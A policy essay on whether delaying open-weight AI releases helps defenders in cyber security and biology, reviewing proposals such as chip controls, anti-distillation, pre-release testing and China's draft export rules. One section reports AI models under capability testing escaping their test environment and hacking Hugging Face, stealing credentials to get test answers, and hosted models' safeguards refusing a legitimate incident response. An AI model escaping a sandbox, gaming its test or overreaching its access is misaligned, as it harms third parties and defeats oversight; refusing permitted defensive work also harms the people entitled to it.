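Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the defender's position is much worse in biology. He did not sign the July 2026 letter supporting open-weight models, which argued among other things that they strengthen defence. In a reply published by Anthropic, he worries that capable models could let attackers quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". In an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls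 biology by far his greatest worry about misuse, because an attack could do so much damage and is so hard to defend against.

Amodei's example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce Covid-19 vaccines. It began in May 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccine that December, so development took well under a year. Making enough vaccine and getting it to people took much longer, especially in poorer countries. "Multi-year" is therefore about right for protecting most of the world, but too pessimistic for developing a vaccine. The claim that an attacker could manage with widely available materials is more doubtful, since many biosecurity experts regard obtaining materials as one of the main obstacles. Amodei presents the imbalance as a worry and says testing should settle it.

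The preparation window is also less useful in biology than in software. A software company can fix a flaw before anyone attacks it, but nobody can make a vaccine against an engineered virus without knowing which virus it will be. Toner therefore wants work on vaccines and antiviral drugs that each protect against many viruses, and on factories that could switch quickly to a new product. This work takes years, and some of it may fail.

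Other defences are faster. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous organism. This mostly takes software and staff, so a willing company could probably start within months. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check, so every supplier has to take part, and how long that takes depends on law. Toner points to the screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so this kind of defence can also be lost after it is in place.

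Stockpiles of masks and other protective equipment could also grow within months, if governments pay for them. Cleaning indoor air with better ventilation, filters or ultraviolet light would help against any airborne germ, including new ones. But the work would probably take many years, because the owners of a country's millions of buildings would have to install and maintain the equipment. These estimates are much rougher than Verizon's figures for patching.

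A five-month delay in biology is therefore best used for screening and stockpiles. For the slower defences, an early start helps far more than a few extra months of lag. Toner argued in 2025 that the window to prepare for one biological danger was already open. OpenAI had reported that its Deep Research system was close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and she considered that forecast clear enough to act on. A three-year project that began then would finish in 2028. Waiting for proof that a model has helped somebody build a weapon would mean starting after the exposure has begun.

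### When the safeguards stop the defenders

Restrictions on hosted models can also hold back the people who are supposed to use the delay to prepare. The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company wanted to use AI models to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

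Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading hosted models. This meant sending them large numbers of real attack commands, which their safeguards blocked. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable as the models that blocked the commands. Hugging Face wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". So the company ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the switch to a Chinese model attracted even more attention than the attack.

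OpenAI (2026), whose models had carried out the attack, explained five days after the disclosure that it had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. It had made the models less likely to refuse and ran them without the filters that customers face. They broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme after Hugging Face had contained the attack.

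This was close to the worst case for a policy of restriction. In the exposure model, defenders who can't use the hosted model have to wait for the open-weight one, just as attackers do. Both sides then get the capability at the same time, so the delay has no benefit but does no harm. It does harm if some attackers get the capability during the lag and defenders don't. Hugging Face was in that position, and so could be a company facing a government with its own advanced models or a criminal with a reliable jailbreak.

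Hugging Face says the case is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises other defenders to have a capable self-hosted model ready before an attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives similar advice and adds that security teams should test any hosted model on real malicious material before they need it.

Trusted access is a remedy only for people who are already in the scheme when something goes wrong. A company under attack can't wait for somebody to check its credentials. According to The Indian Express, security researchers had already complained that the safeguards on Anthropic's strongest models got in the way of defensive work. Anthropic and OpenAI could reduce the problem by vetting many more defenders in advance, but that would also give attackers more accounts to steal or obtain by fraud.

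Hugging Face had an alternative only because open-weight models weren't far behind hosted ones. Zhipu had released GLM-5.2 a month before the disclosure. If open developers had been two years behind, the company would have had to use a much weaker model. Nobody has tested whether an older model could have analyzed the log just as well. A policy that lengthens the lag therefore leaves defenders outside the trusted schemes with weaker models.

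The signatories of the July letter argue that defenders need models with capabilities comparable to their attackers'. The Hugging Face case supports this only in part. GLM-5.2 was clearly weaker at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could still explain what the stronger models had done. The staff needed a model that was good enough and would do the work. Preventing the attack might have been harder, and a better model could have helped more with that.

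Biologists face a similar conflict. Bernardi and colleagues point out that removing a model's knowledge of virology could hinder both a terrorist and the students and scientists who fight disease. If a filter blocks vaccine researchers from using the best model for all five months, they lose the time the restriction was meant to give them.

### Whether anyone uses the time

A delay is wasted if defenders carry on as before, and there is some historical reason to expect that they will. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. They note that measures against smoking came decades after its harm was widely understood. Governments, companies and the public have to agree that there is a problem, and somebody needs the money and authority to act. Most parliaments would struggle to pass a law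 in five months.

Verizon's figures are discouraging too. In the year before Mythos Preview, organisations fixed a smaller share of the most urgent flaws than in the previous year, despite many warnings about AI and hacking.

The little evidence there is suggests that withholding a model prompts people to prepare, rather than making matters worse by giving them the impression that somebody else has dealt with the danger. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview was a public warning, and the TechFinitive columnist dates the change in the pace of patching from that model. Project Glasswing also put defenders to work at once. Governments can act early too. By 2024, two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, were already funding work to protect infrastructure because they expected AI that finds software flaws to spread.

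Defenders might waste a delay, which is a good reason to pair it with defensive work, as Glasswing did, but not to give it up. Even if defenders do nothing, the harm comes five months later, and the people it would have hurt are better off for those months. Publishing the weights on the first day would give slow defenders even less time.

### One capability after another

Once a developer has released a model's weights, the danger lasts for as long as the model is useful to attackers. AISI calls the risk from highly cyber-capable open-weight models "persistent and irreversible". The defences have to last as long as the danger does. For example, if a government lets its stock of masks expire, people are exposed again.

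Toner also worries that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes open-weight models that have already been released much better at hacking. There would then be little or no lag, since the weights would already be public.

One argument for restriction is that the delay recurs with each new hosted model. If the lag holds steady, the public always waits about five months for unrestricted use of new capabilities, and defenders have some time to study them before attackers get them.

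How much a delay helps depends on whether defenders can keep up. Suppose new dangerous capabilities appear every six months, each defence takes eight months, and open-weight models lag hosted ones by five months. The figures below are months from the start.

| Capability | Hosted model has it | Open-weight model has it | Defence ready with separate teams | Defence ready with one team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
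| A | 0 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| C | 12 | 17 | 20 | 24 |

If each danger has its own team, each capability leaves people exposed for three months. They are exposed for nine of the first 20 months, instead of all 20 without restrictions. If one team has to deal with the dangers in turn, the exposure grows from three months for the first capability to five for the second and seven for the third. The delay still shortens each period of exposure by five months, but the defenders fall further behind.

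Toner doubts that her own strategy would work in roughly this situation. If AI advances so fast that society faces several new threats at once, perhaps along with economic and political turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". More capacity for defence and slower progress at the frontier would both help. A longer lag would help less, because the backlog would eventually take longer to clear than any fixed delay allows.

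### Whether a stronger model protects defenders

Some people think that repeated delays solve the problem by themselves, because defenders always have the better model. In Toner's examples, defenders could use GPT-6 to guard against hackers with GPT-5, or Claude 5 to develop vaccines against viruses designed with Claude 4. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of cyber security, where a frontier model might find and fix flaws faster than a widely available one can exploit them.

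But a better model only speeds up the part of the work that a model can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defence against hacking takes four months to find the flaws and write the fixes, then four months to test and install them. A model that does the first part ten times faster cuts the total from eight months to 4.4, which is shorter than a five-month lag, so nobody is exposed. Now suppose that a biological defence takes six months to design and 30 months to trial, manufacture and distribute. The same model cuts the total only from 36 months to 30.6, which leaves more than 25 months of exposure.

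A reader of Toner's essay adds that "automation isn't automatic", meaning that someone must build the stronger model into working defences beforehand. The organisations that most need protection are often the least able to do this. A bank may have staff who can put a frontier model to work within a week of getting access, but a small water company may have one person for all its computers. The water company benefits only once a supplier has used the model to improve products the company already has and someone has installed the update.

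The lead also protects only against attackers who depend on open-weight models, not against a state that trains equally good models of its own or a thief with a copy of the weights. Hugging Face had the weaker model when OpenAI's models attacked it in July 2026. It detected and stopped the attack, but only after they had got into several of its internal systems.

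## What governments and companies propose

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 prompted months of proposals about open-weight models. Their supporters often talk past one another because some want to keep dangerous help from attackers, while others mainly want to slow China's AI industry or stop American companies from depending on it. Asking which premise of the argument about delay a proposal would change helps show what it could do about attackers.

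| Proposal | What it would change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave open release alone | No premise. It relies on defenders gaining more than attackers | The US has no general limit on releasing weights |
| Limit China's access to advanced chips | Premise 2, by lengthening the lag | In force, with new rules in November |
| Stop large-scale distillation | Premise 2, by lengthening the lag | Companies have added defences. The US had punished nobody by mid-November |
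| Test highly capable models before release | Premise 4, by showing which models are dangerous, and premise 2 if a failed test blocks release | Several American proposals |
| Restrict American use of Chinese models | No premise | Federal civilian agencies exclude DeepSeek. Wider limits are proposals |
| License the export of weights from China | Premise 2, by preventing or delaying release | A draft, with registration already compulsory |

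### Leaving open release alone

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, made the industry's case for openness. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that 25 companies, including Nvidia and Palantir, had signed it that day. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, although both sell mostly hosted models.

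The signatories concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they oppose prohibiting release. They argue that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many teams working with open models can find and fix flaws. They add that outsiders may not notice when a hosted model fails, and that relying on a few such models creates single points of failure.

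Zhipu makes a narrower case for releasing GLM-5.3. It argues that programmes for vetted users shut out small defenders, and Hugging Face's trouble with hosted models in July supports this. But the argument supports faster and wider vetting as much as it supports publishing weights.

The letter's comparison with open-source software is weaker than it looks. Someone who finds a mistake in a public program can correct it for everyone who installs the update, but a model's ability to build exploits isn't a mistake, and nobody can remove it from the copies that attackers already have. The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That is reasonable for a hosted model, because the company can add a protection after the first harm, but with published weights it may be too late by then.

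Many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that wider adoption of these models raises demand for the chips. DoorDash, another signatory, uses Kimi for some internal tasks. Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which calls on regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

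OpenAI's position is less clear. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as sharing a position against open-model advocates. OpenAI then signed the letter, and on 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, he thought attacks would probably become much faster and more common once anyone could download a model that hacks about as well as the best hosted ones. This view is compatible with opposing a ban, but it fits poorly with the letter's confident claim that open models help defenders.

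Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has also called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that he can't claim both that the frontier remains valuable and that free models will eliminate the investment needed to reach it. If Ball were right, open models would spread existing dangerous capabilities but slow the arrival of new ones, and that delay would count in their favour for anyone worried about misuse.

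More evidence of attackers using these models has emerged since the letter. In October, researchers at CrowdStrike, a security company that signed the letter, said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Several South Korean banks and other financial institutions were breached in late September and early October. The attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). DeepSeek also offers hosted access, so the attackers may not have run their own copies. The reports also don't show how much the model added to what the attackers could already do, or how many attacks defenders stopped with similar models.

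### Slowing developers by limiting chips

Chip export controls are meant to make it harder for Chinese developers to train strong models. In Anthropic's 27 July post, Amodei says the US should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and should crack down on smuggling. He argues that China cannot build stronger models than America's without American chips, because its own chip production is too limited.

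His main aim is to prevent authoritarian governments from gaining permanent military superiority or using AI for deep repression. He thinks it doesn't matter for that aim whether those governments publish their models' weights, and that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the army. He expects chip controls to help only indirectly against misuse by criminals and terrorists, by making it harder to train models that American law can't reach.

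This proposal has gone further than the others. On 16 November the Trump administration issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Chinese companies had been using such chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites reports that Zhipu has delayed releases because it lacks chips, and an estimate that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months if measures against distillation also succeed.

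In the simple model of exposure, a defence that takes eight months would leave no exposure if the lag were nine months, and three months of exposure if it were five. A defence that takes three years would leave 27 months of exposure even with a nine-month lag. The nine-month figure is a forecast. Tom's Hardware supports it partly with scores from Artificial Analysis, which had recently changed its index in a way that put Chinese models slightly further behind.

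Critics say chip export controls push China to develop substitutes. DeepSeek is already trying to replace foreign chips with Huawei's Ascend chips and is adapting its software to run on them. If Huawei's chips become good enough, the US will have lost both sales and leverage. An article in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying China chips keeps the US ahead. This objection is strong against a policy meant to preserve an American lead for decades, but weaker against one meant to delay China, because a few years of slower progress would help defenders even if Chinese chips then caught up.

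In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are a better chokepoint than weights because they are physical goods. But chip controls can't affect weights that are already public. Controls strict enough to stop a developer from training a new base model also might not stop it from improving an existing one through post-training alone, which is how GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2.

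Nobody has agreed how long a lead would be enough. Qian, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the US needed to be. None had a clear answer, Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Qian thinks that anxiety about losing a race keeps changing how large a lead seems sufficient. For the narrower purpose of protecting people from misuse, the lead should be about as long as it takes to prepare the most important defences. In biology that means years, far longer than even the nine-month estimate.

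The companies' positions here also match their interests. Nvidia loses sales when the US tightens controls, while Anthropic gains from weaker competitors. Amodei says protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his goal.

### Acting against distillation

Amodei also wants the government to deter industrial-scale distillation, because it lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow and so partly evade the chip controls. He thinks distillation can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.

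In April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". In July he said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly accessed American models to build its latest one. The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions and warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that China denies using distillation unfairly and threatened on 27 July to answer any penalties with its own.

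The US has done much less than these statements suggested. On 24 July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said it seemed certain that the administration would add some Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms can supply to them. By mid-October it had added none over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). On 18 November, Reuters reported that officials had still stopped short of punishing Chinese AI companies (*Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, published by NDTV).

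Listing more companies might not achieve much. Zhipu is already on the list, but it released GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face could still use GLM-5.2 in July. Sanctions could make copying more expensive for a developer that wants foreign customers and suppliers, but they usually come after the developer has published the model.

For now, the companies' own defences may matter more. In October Anthropic restricted users' ability to edit the history of a conversation, which people had used to extract the model's reasoning, and increased the separation between older and newer models. These measures act against distillation as it happens, but their value depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from it, which nobody outside the companies has measured well.

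The signatories and Amodei are closer on distillation than their public quarrel suggests. The signatories describe it as a common and legitimate technique, and want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful copying. Amodei quotes this approach with approval. It is hard to write a rule that separates a start-up improving its model with a few thousand purchased answers from a competitor collecting millions through false accounts. Fraud and breach of contract are easier to define than unfair learning, so they are probably the better basis for such a rule.

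### Testing before release

Amodei's third proposal is to require safety testing of every sufficiently capable model before release, whether it is open or hosted and whatever country it comes from. Testers would look for cyber and biological dangers and for signs that the model might act against its developers' intentions. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

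The idea has supporters on both sides of the dispute over openness. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called in July for AI legislation to include mandatory testing of the most advanced models. Bessent helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would vet models with advice from industry. It resembles one by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whose parent company signed the letter. Tech Policy Press published an argument that banning open models is a terrible idea but that they should face the same duty to reduce risk as other models. The officials and executives made their proposals in July, and none was a legal requirement at the time.

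CAISI and the UK's AISI can already do much of the technical work. They published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 within about two weeks of its release as a hosted model. But neither institute can order a developer to submit a model or withhold it. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out. By then the results could help defenders but not prevent the release.

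Mandatory testing would affect open-weight and hosted models differently, even if the same rules applied to both. A hosted model could pass because of its filters and account checks. A fair test of an open-weight model has to assume, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, that users will remove its safeguards. Above some level of capability, a hosted model could therefore pass while an equally capable open-weight model failed, and the test would amount to a ban on releasing such weights. This difference would reflect a real difference in risk, but it would also help companies that sell hosted models.

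Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, finds Anthropic's worries about cyber security credible but says restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated actors from obtaining advanced capabilities. Letting an independent institute set the safety thresholds and run the tests would reduce the risk of regulatory capture, but it would do little about a state that can train its own model.

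Amodei expects too much from testing in one respect. He disputes the signatories' claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and says rigorous tests should settle such questions. Tests can show that a model builds exploits or gives good advice about viruses, but not who will benefit more after release, because that depends on how fast hospitals install updates and how many people want to attack them.

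An American regulator could forbid an American company to publish a model that failed pre-release tests. If the developer is Chinese, the US would need its cooperation even to test the weights before release. Moonshot and Zhipu both planned to offer their models as hosted services for about two weeks before publishing the weights, long enough for outsiders to run some tests. If a model failed, the US could ask the developer or the Chinese government to delay the release, threaten sanctions, and order American websites not to distribute the weights. Copies on foreign sites would remain available. The most reliable benefit of testing would be a warning to American defenders, who could start preparing about two weeks before the weights came out.

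Amodei accepts this limit. He writes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that "even the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] would need to be on board". He also mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training as one possible way to make open-weight models safer. Modular training would target premise 3, and if it worked, a developer could pass the test and still release its model's weights.

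### Restricting the use of Chinese models

In July, Axios reported that American officials had explored ways to discourage companies from using Chinese AI without banning it. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists the options as regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and security warnings. By 18 November the administration was considering a milder measure that would require companies to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. It would apply, for example, to Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support.

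Two days later, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, called for tougher limits. They want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Federal civilian agencies already exclude DeepSeek under a Department of Homeland Security order. The chairmen's recommendations have no legal force.

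Their best argument is that companies could come to depend on these AI models. A House committee warned in 2012 about network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Garbarino and Moolenaar fear AI models will be even harder to remove, because companies adapt and rename them and build them into other products. A model might also have security problems that ordinary tests miss. These are good reasons for a power company to be careful about what it installs.

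Federal purchasing rules give little reason to expect less misuse, because a hacker who downloads GLM-5.3 doesn't have to follow them. Amodei rejects a ban on business use for the same reason. He writes that the people likely to misuse a model "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", so a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without addressing the danger. The signatories reject a ban because they think open models are valuable, and they expect a ban to raise costs, reduce competition and leave defenders with fewer tools. If an open-weight model turned out to be dangerous, the signatories would have to weigh those benefits against the danger, but Amodei's objection would still stand.

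The chairmen also say that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in cyber security. Their example, GLM-5.3, came about five months after Mythos Preview, well within the range of lags that testers have measured. It is evidence that six months was never a very safe margin, rather than that the lag suddenly collapsed.

Garbarino and Moolenaar also recommend building a competitive American alternative to cheap Chinese models. This would reduce dependence on China, but a strong American open-weight model would be as easy for an attacker to download as a Chinese one. Just Security published the opposite warning, that shutting down American open-weight development would steer the world towards Chinese models and probably wouldn't slow China's progress. Both points are reasons to test American open-weight models before release, but they don't suggest that restrictions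 in one country would contain a capability.

### Rules on the release of weights

The European Union's AI Act applies to open-weight models from any country if their developers place them on the European market. It exempts open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork unless they have "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, developers of models with systemic risk have had to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act doesn't forbid developers to publish weights, but the European Commission can order a model off the market. Such an order would affect companies that host the model in Europe but not private copies.

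California's SB 53, which the governor signed in 2025, requires large developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a safety plan and report on their risk assessments, but it lets them release the weights.

China's draft rules could have a larger effect, because most of the strongest open-weight models come from there. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by an American law firm, sets out the details. The draft would prohibit the export of AI technology for generating malicious code that meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would require a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of these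 conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities when the developer exports it

Numerical thresholds like these can miss capable models. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly half the European threshold and an eighteenth of the Chinese one, although it nearly matched GPT-5. GLM-5.3 has only about 750 billion parameters. The European Commission can designate a model as risky on other grounds, and the Chinese ranking condition could cover efficient models too. But a ranking doesn't set a fixed limit on danger. Under the ranking condition, a model in eleventh place next year could leave China without a licence, even though it may be better at hacking than this year's leader.

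The draft also exempts AI technology that has entered the public domain, including by open-source release, so it is unclear whether a developer needs permission to publish weights for the first time. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson promised immediate clearance for open-source technology once a developer files the paperwork. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, quoted by Shivam, says it is unclear what this would mean in practice. If clearance is automatic, Beijing will learn of releases from the filings but will not block them.

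The ministries took comments until 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December. Exporters must already register before sending any listed technology abroad. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, lists licensing model weights to foreign users as an activity that needs registration, and warns companies not to treat the draft's exemptions as already in force.

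Chinese companies have started to change their releases before the rules are final. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Withholding the weights is more dependable, because someone with enough skill could train a published model to hack again. It also lets Alibaba charge for access, so the company may have had a commercial reason too.

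These rules could do more to contain hacking ability than any American restriction on use, because they apply to developers before they publish a model. But Beijing may have little interest in protecting everyone else. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, says Beijing increasingly views such capabilities as strategic assets. If China kept a model within the country, most criminals couldn't get it, but the Chinese state could still use it.

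Talks between the two governments could in principle fill some of these gaps. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall noted in September that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were set to discuss AI safety. They don't seem to have reached an agreement on releasing weights since then. Biology may be the easiest place to start, since Amodei thinks China also has an interest in preventing AI-assisted biological weapons. The October draft offers some support for this, because it would also prohibit the export of gain-of-function techniques for modifying dangerous microbes. An agreement would still need to settle which test results make a model too dangerous to release openly, and how each government could check what the other's developers had built.
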